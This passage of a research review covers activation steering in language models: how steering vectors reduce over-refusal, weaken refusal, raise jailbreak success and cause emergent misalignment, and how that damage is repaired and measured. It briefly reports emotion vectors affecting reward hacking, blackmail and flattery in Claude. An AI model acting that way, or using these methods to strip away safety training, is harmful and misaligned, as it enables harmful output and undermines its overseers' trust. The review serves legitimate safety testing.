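|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 45.1% | 49.9% | 68.6% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 5.2% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Harmful output, all prompts | 51.9% | 47.3% | 31.3% |

Steering caused few extra refusals of harmless prompts, about four out of 210, although a set this small gives only a rough estimate. Borah and colleagues report a 52% relative improvement in refusal, with the refusal rate over all prompts rising from 41.3% to 62.8%. Nearly a third of answers were still harmful. The method worked best when the harmful intent was explicit and failed more often on technical requests that could also be legitimate.

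The short paper's formula subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one, so adding the vector should make a request look safer and refusal less likely. Refusals rose instead, so the formula probably has the wrong sign.

### Steering only when a request appears harmful

A more selective method first checks the request and then decides whether to steer. If the check triggers steering too often, it can make the model much less useful, as Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTSTEER* when they tested three methods from 2025 alongside their own. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each answered, and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

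| Method | XSTest, Llama | XSTest, Qwen | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.6% | 96.8% | 74.6% | 82.9% |
| CAST | 87.6% | 93.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 94.4% | 90.4% | 71.8% | 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6% | 95.2% | 74.3% | 83.2% |

CAST steers when an activation at a chosen layer passes a threshold. On Llama, the threshold that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts also triggered steering on many maths problems, and maths accuracy fell almost to zero. SafeSwitch did not affect maths, but it refused many more harmless questions that sound dangerous. A competitor ran these tests, and the original developers might have tuned their methods better. The results still show that a check for when to steer has to work on ordinary tasks as well as on safety benchmarks.

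ALTSTEER compares the activation at the end of the prompt with a refusal direction at every layer, and steers only if the average cosine similarity is positive. Kwon and colleagues derived the refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful ones that it answered, which cancels out much of the harmful content. On Llama, the check flagged 76.5% of harmful requests, and 95.9% of the requests it flagged were harmful.

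Once the check is triggered, ALTSTEER tries to make refusals more useful. It adds the refusal direction and a second direction, which points from bare refusals towards refusals that include an explanation and a safe alternative. During the reply, it weakens the first direction and strengthens the second, so the model declines and then suggests something safer. For example, if a student asks for someone else's password, a useful reply might decline and then explain how to recover the student's own account.

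On Llama, ALTSTEER raised the share of replies to harmful requests that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. But the share of those alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying the figures shows that replies with an unsafe alternative went from about 2% to 13% of the total, a substantial drawback of friendlier refusals. Qwen already offered alternatives 89.8% of the time, and ALTSTEER slightly reduced the share of replies with a safe alternative, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

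ALTSTEER also did not make Llama refuse more often. On AdvBench, refusals went from 93.5% to 92.3%. This makes sense because the check looks for signs of refusal, so it tends to stay off when a harmful request produces none. A check for harm could catch some of those requests if the model's activations mark the harm.

### Steering against over-refusal

The same methods can make a model more willing to answer harmless questions. Cao, Yang and Zhao, in *SCANS*, add a refusal vector when a request appears harmful and subtract it when the request appears harmless. They classify each request by appending a short agreeing reply and comparing the resulting change in activations with the average change for known harmful requests.

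They tested four models on XSTest, which has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, and measured general knowledge with the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Each cell gives the result before and after steering.

| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58.0% → 9.2% | 100% → 93.5% | 47.2 → 40.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 34.4% → 7.2% | 99.5% → 97.5% | 53.6 → 53.0 |
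| Vicuna-7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 88.0% → 87.0% | 49.9 → 46.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 98.0% → 93.5% | 55.8 → 55.0 |

Llama-2-7B answered 122 more of the safe questions and 13 more of the unsafe ones. On OKTest, another set of safe questions with alarming words, its refusal rate fell from 53.7% to 0.3%. It lost a considerable 6.7 points on MMLU, but the two larger models lost less than a point.

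The balance between refusing unsafe questions and answering safe ones depends heavily on the cutoff between harmful and harmless. Moving the cutoff by 0.05 in one direction raised Llama-2-7B's refusals of safe questions from 9.2% to 33.2%, and moving it by 0.05 in the other direction reduced its refusals of unsafe questions from 93.5% to 71.0%. Cao and colleagues could choose a cutoff that worked well on their tests, but a deployed model would face requests that those tests don't cover.

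In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé looked for this kind of weakness in newer models. They compared five ways of deriving a vector to reduce over-refusal, and gave each method examples of harmful requests that the model should still refuse. A trained classifier scored the answers for harmfulness, and they defined safety as 1 minus that score. They measured it first on ordinary harmful requests and then on 100 such requests combined with 25 jailbreaks. The results for difference in means are typical.

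| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Safety, ordinary requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly did not change significantly, and safety on ordinary harmful requests held up fairly well. But safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.05 to 0.30 in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would miss this unintended loss of refusal.

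One of the five methods removes from the over-refusal vector whatever it shares with a vector for justified refusal, which should protect justified refusals. It mostly did so on ordinary harmful requests, but under jailbreaks Llama-3.1-8B's safety score still fell from 0.55 to 0.30.

Goyal and Daumé explain this using activations at the last token of the prompt. With a jailbreak, harmful requests lie much closer to harmless ones there, so a vector that makes the model answer harmless requests also affects the disguised harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this is a poor place to check for harm, because activations there mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Checking at the end of the request itself might better separate harmful requests from harmless ones, unless the jailbreak has also changed how the model represents the request's harmfulness.

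## Why can steering weaken safety training?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, but often does not remove its ability to answer them. A model that refuses to explain something dangerous may still have learned the explanation from its original training data. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) cites several earlier studies for the view that safety training only suppresses unsafe abilities.

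Each time a model gets a request, it computes whether to refuse from the same activations that represent tone, topic and format. A vector added to those activations can therefore change whether the model refuses, even if the developer added it for another purpose. Steering can't supply knowledge that a model never learned, so filtering hazardous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, offers some protection that doesn't depend on refusal.

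In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on one direction, and that suppressing it left most general benchmark scores nearly unchanged. When steering weakens refusal, developers therefore can't assume that it will also garble the text enough to make harmful answers useless.

### The happiness vector

Zou and colleagues found an early case of this while studying emotion. They had GPT-4 write over 1,200 short scenarios that evoke one of six emotions without naming it, such as hearing a street musician play your favourite song perfectly. From these they derived a vector for each emotion in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They gave the model 500 harmful instructions. It complied with none of them without steering, none with the sadness vector, and all of them with the happiness vector.

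Zou and colleagues compare this to psychology experiments in which people in a good mood were more willing to do what others asked. The explanation may be simpler. In their example, the model with the happiness vector starts its answer by saying how thrilled it is to help, and text that starts like this rarely turns into a refusal. With the sadness vector, the model apologises and pleads with the user to stay, which it can easily do without helping.

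Zou and colleagues scored only compliance, which rose from 0 to 100%. They did not rate whether the answers were coherent, accurate or usable, and the one answer they print breaks off before it gives any instructions. They also did not compare the happiness vector with a random vector of the same size. The sadness result is not very informative, because compliance was already at 0% and could not have fallen further.

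Emotion directions also affected how often a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, engaged in reward hacking, blackmail and flattery in a study that Billa cites. These behaviours are different from complying with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests why models represent emotions. Training pushes a model to act like a character with human traits, so it may develop internal machinery that imitates human psychology.

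### Vectors that make a model more useful

Developers may want to steer a model just to make it more helpful or easier to use. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, all from 2023 or 2024. One contrasts agreement with refusal, using only harmless instructions, and should reduce over-refusal. The other contrasts requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read.

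Both vectors had the intended effect. The first vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma, but only from 9% to 6% on Llama-2 and from 2% to 0% on Llama-3. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

Both vectors also made the models easier to jailbreak. Xiong and colleagues used 400 harmful requests and automated attacks that keep rewriting a request in response to the model's answers. The simulated attacker could only send text and could not control the steering. Xiong and colleagues report that success rates rose to over 80%. That figure includes whatever the attacks achieve against an unsteered model, so it doesn't measure the effect of steering alone.

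One proposed explanation is that steering changes the first few tokens of the answer, where safety training has much of its effect. For example, a JSON answer normally opens with a bracket, so a vector that makes the bracket more likely leaves less probability for the apology that would begin a refusal.

Even a modest drop in how often a model refuses matters when an attacker keeps trying. Suppose a model refuses a disguised request 95% of the time, and steering lowers the score for refusing by 2 relative to the score for answering. The model then refuses 72% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 40% to 96%.

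### An audit of personality traits

Li and colleagues tested vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, including flattery, openness and self-awareness. They steered six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that showed the trait and on answers that showed its opposite. A judging model classified replies to harmful requests as safe, harmful or incomprehensible, so garbled text was not counted as harmful.

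Steering typically changed the share of harmful replies by less than 15 percentage points when the harmful requests contained no jailbreak. With either of two simple jailbreaks, steering often raised the share by more than 30 points for some traits. Across all the tests, the largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies to 4% of requests without steering, 42% with the self-awareness vector, and 80% with both the vector and a jailbreak. The total rise of 76 points is more than steering caused in any test, so the jailbreak must account for at least 19 of those points.

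The meaning of a trait is a poor guide to how its vector will affect safety. As one might expect, steering towards flattery or openness generally made the models more compliant. But steering towards coordination with other AI systems, or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, made harmful replies less common.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues found that the angle between each vector and the model's refusal direction better predicts how steering affects refusal. Steering with a vector that points partly away from refusal makes refusal less likely, even if most of the vector's length lies in directions unrelated to refusal.

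Suppose that due east on the flat map is the refusal direction, and that a model refuses whenever an activation's eastward reading is above 3. The vector for some other trait is (−0.3, 0.95), which points mostly north but slightly west. A harmful request has a reading of 4. Adding the vector with a strength of 2 lowers the reading to 3.4, and a jailbreak alone lowers it to 3.5, so the model still refuses in both cases. Together they lower it to 2.9, and the model answers. This would explain why a vector that seems safe on ordinary requests can do much more damage once someone tries a jailbreak.

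The angle predicted how much a vector changed harmful compliance very well in five of the six models, but not at all in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Under the jailbreak that showed the clearest effect, it accounted for 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in those five models. On Qwen2.5-32B, a 0.1 lower cosine similarity was associated with about 19 more points of harmful compliance per unit of steering strength, compared with under 4 points on Llama-2-7B.

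Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. The evidence for that is weaker, because the same steering strength can shift one model's activations more than another's, depending on how long the vectors are relative to the activations.

The overlap also affected harmless requests. In the Qwen models, over-refusal fell with the self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, and rose sharply with the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal. A vector that appears to make a model safer may therefore only make it refuse more requests of every kind.

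### Repairing the vector

If the overlap causes the problem, a developer could remove it from the vector before using it. In the example, projection turns (−0.3, 0.95) into (0, 0.95), which no longer changes the refusal reading. When Li and colleagues did this with real vectors, the effect of steering on harmful compliance shrank by an average of only 11 to 25%, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-14B, the average change under one jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

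The angle predicts the damage well, so it is odd that removing the overlap repairs so little of it. The most likely explanation is that a vector that overlaps with this one direction usually overlaps with others too. Li and colleagues suggest that several directions contribute to refusal, which fits the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. Later layers may also recreate the part that the projection removed.

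Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, therefore let an optimiser search for a better direction to remove. With $v$ for the original vector and $r$ for the learned direction, which has length 1, the repaired vector is

$$v^* = v - (r^\top v)\,r$$

The search looks for the $r$ that best preserves the model's tendency to begin a refusal when it gets a harmful request, subject to two conditions. On prompts about the intended trait, the output must stay close to what the original vector produces. Refusals of harmless prompts must also not become more likely than they are without steering. Li and Kasneci call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name.

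The tests covered vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They used plain harmful requests and six jailbreaks, three of which were not used in the search. Each cell shows the average share of harmful replies, followed by the share in the worst combination of trait and attack.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
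| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The learned direction did far better than the standard refusal direction. On both Qwen models, the average share of harmful replies was lower than without steering. On Llama, the average was within one percentage point of the unsteered level, but the worst case was 8.3%, compared with 4.7% without steering.

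The repaired vectors kept most or all of the intended effect. Their effect, as scored by a judging model, was about 105% of the original on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was only about 75% when steering towards a trait rather than away from it.

The repair hardly changed over-refusal on ordinary instructions. On XSTest's harmless questions, the repaired vectors caused up to about 4 points more over-refusal than the originals. The largest increases were on Llama, where the original vectors had reduced refusals below the unsteered model's level and the repair mostly undid that reduction.

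Both conditions were necessary, because a search that optimizes only for safety will produce a model that refuses almost everything. When Li and Kasneci dropped both conditions in a test on Llama, compliance with harmful requests fell slightly below its unsteered level, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

The harmful and useful parts of a vector also don't separate completely. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one reduced harmful replies a little further but cut the intended effect by more than half. All three traits were among the easiest to steer, and the repair may work less well for vectors that start with a weaker effect.

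### Side effects beyond refusal

A repair aimed at refusal does not fix the other behaviours that a vector may disturb. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured these with 17 datasets covering seven perspectives: harmfulness, hallucination, bias, reasoning, honesty about facts, social behaviour (including flattery and attempts to keep the user chatting), and moral and political judgement. The study used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmfulness, hallucination or bias, then measured how the behaviours it had not targeted changed.

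They summarise the side effects as entanglement. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ without steering, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the perspective they were steering, then

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_d \left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

If three scores change by 0, 2 and −10 points, the entanglement is 5.9. One large change counts for more than several small ones, and an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size. Entanglement measures how much a vector disturbs a model, but not whether the model has become less safe.

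Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, by over 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. The largest single loss in social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2% in every case, so a developer who checked only a reasoning benchmark would miss nearly all of these changes.

Steering against hallucination had some of the strangest side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to stop it from contradicting the text it had been given, the model became partly jailbroken, much more openly biased, and worse at choosing the moral option in ethical dilemmas. These effects appeared even with conditional steering, which acts only on selected inputs. Steering with the same aim also shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

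Conditional steering still helped in most cases. It was about as effective as steering every input without first screening out disruptive vectors, and it caused less entanglement. It did badly when the target was bias. Siu and colleagues think this is because questions about bias resemble the everyday prompts they used to set the trigger, so the steering came on too often.

### Harmful answers that stay coherent

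A vector can also carry over a fault from the model it came from. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found that steering the original models with vectors derived from these fine-tuned models can have the same result, without any change to the original models' weights.

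On one set of harmful requests, the unmodified Qwen3.5-27B gave no answers that were both harmful and coherent. The share of such answers rose to 19.8% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 23.3% with the steering vector. Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning on all six models in the study. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure examples caused no comparable increase, so the increase came from what the vector contained, not from steering itself.

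The experiment also shows why incoherence is not a reliable safeguard, since the model gave readable harmful answers at moderate steering strengths. As Cao and colleagues increased the strength, the share of coherent harmful answers rose, then fell to zero. At that point the average coherence score was about 4 out of 100, and only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. The share fell because the model could no longer produce sensible answers of any kind, not because it had become safe again.

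### What to test before deployment

Cao and colleagues recommend testing the steered model that people will use, since testing the weights alone doesn't measure the vector's effects. Developers should run the same tests on the unsteered model for comparison. If an application both adds and subtracts a vector, they need to test both directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, either adding or subtracting Li and Kasneci's original vectors increased harmful compliance under several jailbreaks.

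Goyal and Daumé divide the tests into three kinds. General tests check that the text is still fluent and that unrelated abilities survive. Control tests check related behaviour, such as whether a model steered away from over-refusal still refuses ordinary harmful requests. Robustness tests check that this behaviour holds up under unfamiliar conditions, including jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are essential because they exposed the loss of refusal that Goyal and Daumé's other tests mostly missed. Some jailbreaks should adapt to the steered model's answers, as Xiong and colleagues' attacks did, because a real attacker can also keep trying.

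Tests should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, or a vector could pass by making the model refuse more. They should also measure flattery, bias and political opinions, which changed a lot in Siu and colleagues' experiments. A judge should score harm and coherence separately, because otherwise a model that writes nonsense will look safe.

The angle between a vector and the refusal direction is quick to calculate and can help a developer decide which vectors to test first. It can't replace the tests, because it predicted nothing on Qwen2.5-3B, and most of the damage to safety remained after Li and colleagues removed the overlap with the refusal direction. Developers who use someone else's vector should also find out which model and data it came from.

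The number of test requests also matters. If a steered model gives no harmful answers to 100 independent requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. As with truthfulness vectors, developers need to repeat the tests for each steering strength and combination of vectors, and whenever they change the model.

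## How is damage to the text measured?

Steering damages text to varying degrees, and a test that detects one kind of damage can miss another. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards caution and asks it how long to boil an egg. Without steering, the model answers, "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." The invented answers below get worse from top to bottom.

| Damage | Steered answer |
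|---|---|
| Changed style | "Whoa, hot water! Seven minutes gets you a runny yolk, ten a firm one." |
| Vagueness | "Take care, and boil it for a suitable time, depending on various factors." |
| Contradiction | "Seven minutes is safest for a soft yolk. Never boil an egg for seven minutes." |
| Repetition | "Be careful with the water and be careful with the water and be careful with the water" |
| Nonsense | "Careful the yolk of minutes, hot whether seven unto spoon." |

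Real damage doesn't always follow this order, and a model can start to repeat itself without ever having contradicted itself.

### Perplexity and repeated phrases

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, takes little compute and usually rises when text turns into nonsense. The steered model is a poor choice for scoring, because the vector raises the probability of the words it pushes into the text. If steering raises the probability of "careful" from 1/64 to 1/2, an answer full of "careful" will get a low perplexity from the steered model. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the text with the original, unsteered model. An outside model also works, and it lets researchers compare several steered models by the same standard. Either way, unusual text scores worse even if the researcher wanted it, for example when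 steering a model to tell jokes.

Repetition has the opposite problem. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence ten times. The scoring model gives each token in the first copy a probability of 1/16 and each token in the second copy 1/2. By the third copy it has recognised the pattern, and gives every remaining token 0.99. The perplexity of the 100 tokens is

$$\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{16}\right)^{10} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} (0.99)^{80}\right]^{-1/100} \approx 1.43$$

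If each token of a sensible answer had a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8. An answer that repeats the same words in a loop might have a perplexity of 1.4, so a researcher who treats lower perplexity as better would prefer the loop. Averages can also hide the damage. If half of a model's answers are such loops and the other half are rambling text with a perplexity of 14.6, the average is 8, the same as for the sensible answer.

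Counting repeated phrases detects loops directly. The repetitive egg answer contains 15 overlapping three-word phrases, but only six are different, so 60% repeat an earlier one. The count would miss the nonsense answer, which has no repeated phrases, and would wrongly flag a song with a chorus.

### Benchmarks and judges

Accuracy benchmarks show whether a model can still pick out the right answer. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to measure both the intended change in behaviour and the model's general ability. These questions are simple to score but, as with TruthfulQA, don't test the model's writing.

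A language model can judge the coherence of a whole answer. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate coherence from 0, for text that isn't valid English, to 100, for an answer that clearly understands the question. They checked the judge against three people, who compared pairs of answers and agreed with it 91.7% of the time. Each pair contained one answer that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30, so the check shows that the judge can detect severe damage but doesn't show whether it can reliably tell a score of 70 from one of 80.

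The judging instructions are also slightly inconsistent, because they allow a completely wrong answer to score 100 but require a perfect answer to contain no hallucinations. A vector meant to make a model invent facts could therefore lower the coherence score just by working as intended.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use several scores at once. A judging model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the intended concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

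$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. The drawback is that an overall score of zero could mean nonsense, an irrelevant answer or a good answer on which steering had no effect, so the separate scores still matter.

Scoring relevance and fluency separately reveals damage that a fluency test alone would miss. In the English tests on Gemma-2-2B that Yang and colleagues report, all 13 ways of changing the model's behaviour, including prompting and fine-tuning, reduced relevance more than fluency. One steering method, FLAS, reduced relevance by 0.67 points and fluency by 0.15, so much of its damage was in readable text that no longer answered the question.

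Testing only in English can also understate the damage. When Yang and colleagues steered with a difference in means, concept expression rose by about 0.31 points both in English and, on average, in four other languages. Fluency fell by 0.26 points in English but by 0.58 in the other languages, and relevance fell by 0.27 in English but by 0.61 in the others.

### When nonsense counts as compliance

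The most important scoring error for safety claims is counting nonsense as compliance. Many tests count an answer as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot", and nonsense rarely does.

Suppose a strongly steered model gets 100 harmful requests. It refuses 20, gives harmful help with 10 and produces nonsense for the other 70. A search for refusal phrases would count the nonsense as compliance, giving a compliance rate of 80%, eight times the true rate of harmful help. A researcher could then conclude that steering had removed the model's safety training, when it had mostly damaged the model's ability to write coherent text.

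*Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares such a phrase search with an independent judge on 160 answers at eight steering strengths. The two agreed on 78.1% of answers overall, but on only 60% and 50% at the two highest strengths, where many answers were repetitive loops with no refusal phrase. In all but one of the disagreements, only the judge counted the answer as a refusal. Some of the loops may still have expressed reluctance, or the judge may have mistaken broken text for refusal.

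Phrase searches also miss refusals written in good English. A model can decline by explaining that a request relies on a harmful stereotype, without writing "I cannot". In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase search matched human labels on 68% of 50 answers and caught 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier matched the labels on 86% and caught 84% of the refusals.

A better test also asks whether the answer would be any use. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a scoring guide in which a judge decides whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula, in which both ratings are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

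$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

If an answer does not refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, it scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. Nonsense scores close to zero, which is right for a measure of how much an answer helps with a harmful request.

However, it would be wrong to read that zero as a refusal. Under one version of the judge's instructions in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), an answer with no relevant content counts as a refusal. In the invented example, this rule would give a refusal rate of 90% and make the broken model look very safe. The phrase search would misclassify the same 70 answers in the opposite direction.

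Measuring coherence and refusal together can show whether a model is declining a request or failing to understand it. Cao and colleagues found that the unsteered Qwen3.5-27B refused all 313 harmful requests in one test with an average coherence of 95 out of 100, so it was clearly declining them. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses a judge to assess both properties, so its steering score falls when the text becomes incoherent.

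Even readable answers need clear rules for classification. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a judge uses written criteria to classify answers as compliance, refusal or ambiguous. A warning followed by the harmful content counts as compliance, while an answer that stays on the subject but leaves out the harmful specifics counts as refusal.

### How coherence falls as strength rises

Izawa and colleagues measured the damage from steering at a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They derived vectors for six personas, including a humorous, a passionate and a defeatist persona, the last of which they call "loser". Each vector is the difference in means between answers to system prompts that ask for the trait and answers to system prompts that ask for a neutral style.

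The table shows scores for two of their examples from Qwen, a humorous answer about recycling and a defeatist one about a missed deadline. The system prompt already asked for the trait, so the answers show some of it even at strength 0.

| Steering strength | Humour | Coherence | Defeatism | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
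| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

For the recycling answer, a strength of 1 raised humour by 3 points and lowered coherence by 33. At higher strengths the answer became both less funny and less coherent, and at 2.5 it was largely the word "like" repeated. At a strength of 1, the defeatist answer gained 35 points on its trait and lost 19 points of coherence. A strength that works for one trait can therefore ruin the text when used for another, even in the same model.

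Coherence also depends on whether the vector is added or subtracted. When Izawa and colleagues subtracted a vector to suppress a trait, coherence fell only when they steered too strongly. When they added the vector to amplify the trait, coherence fell at lower strengths and more steeply. Their explanation is that suppressing a trait moves the model towards neutral answers, which it often produces, while amplifying one moves it towards extreme text that it rarely produces. This is plausible, and the pattern held for all six personas in both models. However, part of the difference may come from the judge, which could give extreme personas lower coherence scores even when the text is coherent.

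The usual measures did not predict the collapse in coherence. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except the one that invents facts, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. In Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence did not fall equally in both. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely, but not exactly. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, fell modestly and only after coherence had dropped.

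Some of this gap may come from how Izawa and colleagues generated text for the tests. For MMLU and IFEval, the software always chose the most likely token, but for the coherence test it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, so an unlikely token could disrupt the rest of the answer. A fairer comparison would choose tokens the same way in every test. Even so, a developer whose users will see randomly sampled text needs to test that text, because MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage.

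### Steering only a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is the wrong place to steer. It combines the output of every earlier block, so a vector derived there also contains information unrelated to the persona, and steering amplifies that too. So they looked for the place where the persona first appears.

Each attention block consists of parallel parts called heads, whose outputs the model adds together. Izawa and colleagues computed a persona vector for every head and scored it by its dot product with the vector for the whole block. In one layer of each model, the same three heads usually had the highest scores, and the researchers call these style modulation heads. Switching off high-scoring heads in Qwen, starting with these three, sharply reduced persona expression but left coherence and MMLU accuracy stable.

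They then compared steering these heads with steering other places in the same layer. For each place, they calculated the highest average trait score that steering could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the residual stream after the MLP block. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. All three exceptions on Llama involved amplifying harmful traits, which may depend on more than style.

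The method may be harder to apply to larger models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers. The method was also less necessary in Gemma, which stayed coherent when they steered whole attention blocks strongly enough to get the highest trait scores.

### Damage in readable text

A single coherence score doesn't show what has changed in an answer that is still readable. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares steered and unsteered answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 11 sets of questions. A judging model listed 1,028 possible differences in a sample of 288 pairs. A person merged these into 26 properties of the text, such as formality, ambiguity and reasoning depth, and the judging model scored each from 0 to 2.

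To check the judge, a person scored 120 pairs of answers on all 26 properties. Adarsh and colleagues kept the 15 properties for which the person and the judge agreed well enough about which answer had more of the property. For 12 of these, agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They tested every combination of model, question set and property, and found a statistically significant change in 424 of 495 cases. With hundreds of questions in each set and eight steering strengths, even a small change can be significant, so the direction of the changes is more informative. Ambiguity increased significantly in 94% of the tests, contradiction in 91%, metaphor in 76% and repetition in 61%. Formality and the use of evidence fell more often than they rose. Reasoning depth increased in Qwen but decreased in the other two models.

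The results for ambiguity, contradiction and metaphor are the most consistent, but the human check provides little evidence about them because each property appeared in fewer than 15% of the 120 pairs. Two raters who mark a property as absent from almost every pair will agree on most pairs, even if they disagree about which few contain it.

Perplexity also failed to detect most of these changes. Its correlation with any of the 15 properties was at most 0.38. Perplexity measures how predictable text is, so it can stay low even when a model contradicts itself, if the sentences are short and predictable.

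Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo six of the changes by adding a second vector for the affected property. If $v_b$ is the behaviour vector and $v_d$ the vector for a property such as formality, the simplest version is

$$h' = h + \alpha v_b \pm k|\alpha|\, v_d$$

The correction uses a plus sign to restore a property that steering removed and a minus sign to remove one that steering introduced. Its strength, $k|\alpha|$, grows with the steering strength, $\alpha$. The correction was applied only to answers whose score had moved from one extreme to the other, and $k$ was increased until the score returned to its original value.

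This worked in 78% of cases. The rate was 93% for evaluative language (words that judge something as good or bad) and 48% for repetition. For reasoning depth, it was 96% for removing excess reasoning but only 63% for restoring lost reasoning. The 78% is somewhat optimistic, because it uses the best of three versions of the method for each model, property and direction, and the best value of $k$ for each answer. A developer would also first need to detect which answers had changed.

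The intended behaviour survived in 93% of the successful corrections. Multiplying this by the success rate of the corrections suggests that about 72% of attempts both restored the property and kept the behaviour. Adarsh and colleagues counted the behaviour as kept if the model still preferred the same answer out of two options, which doesn't guarantee that its written answer still showed it.

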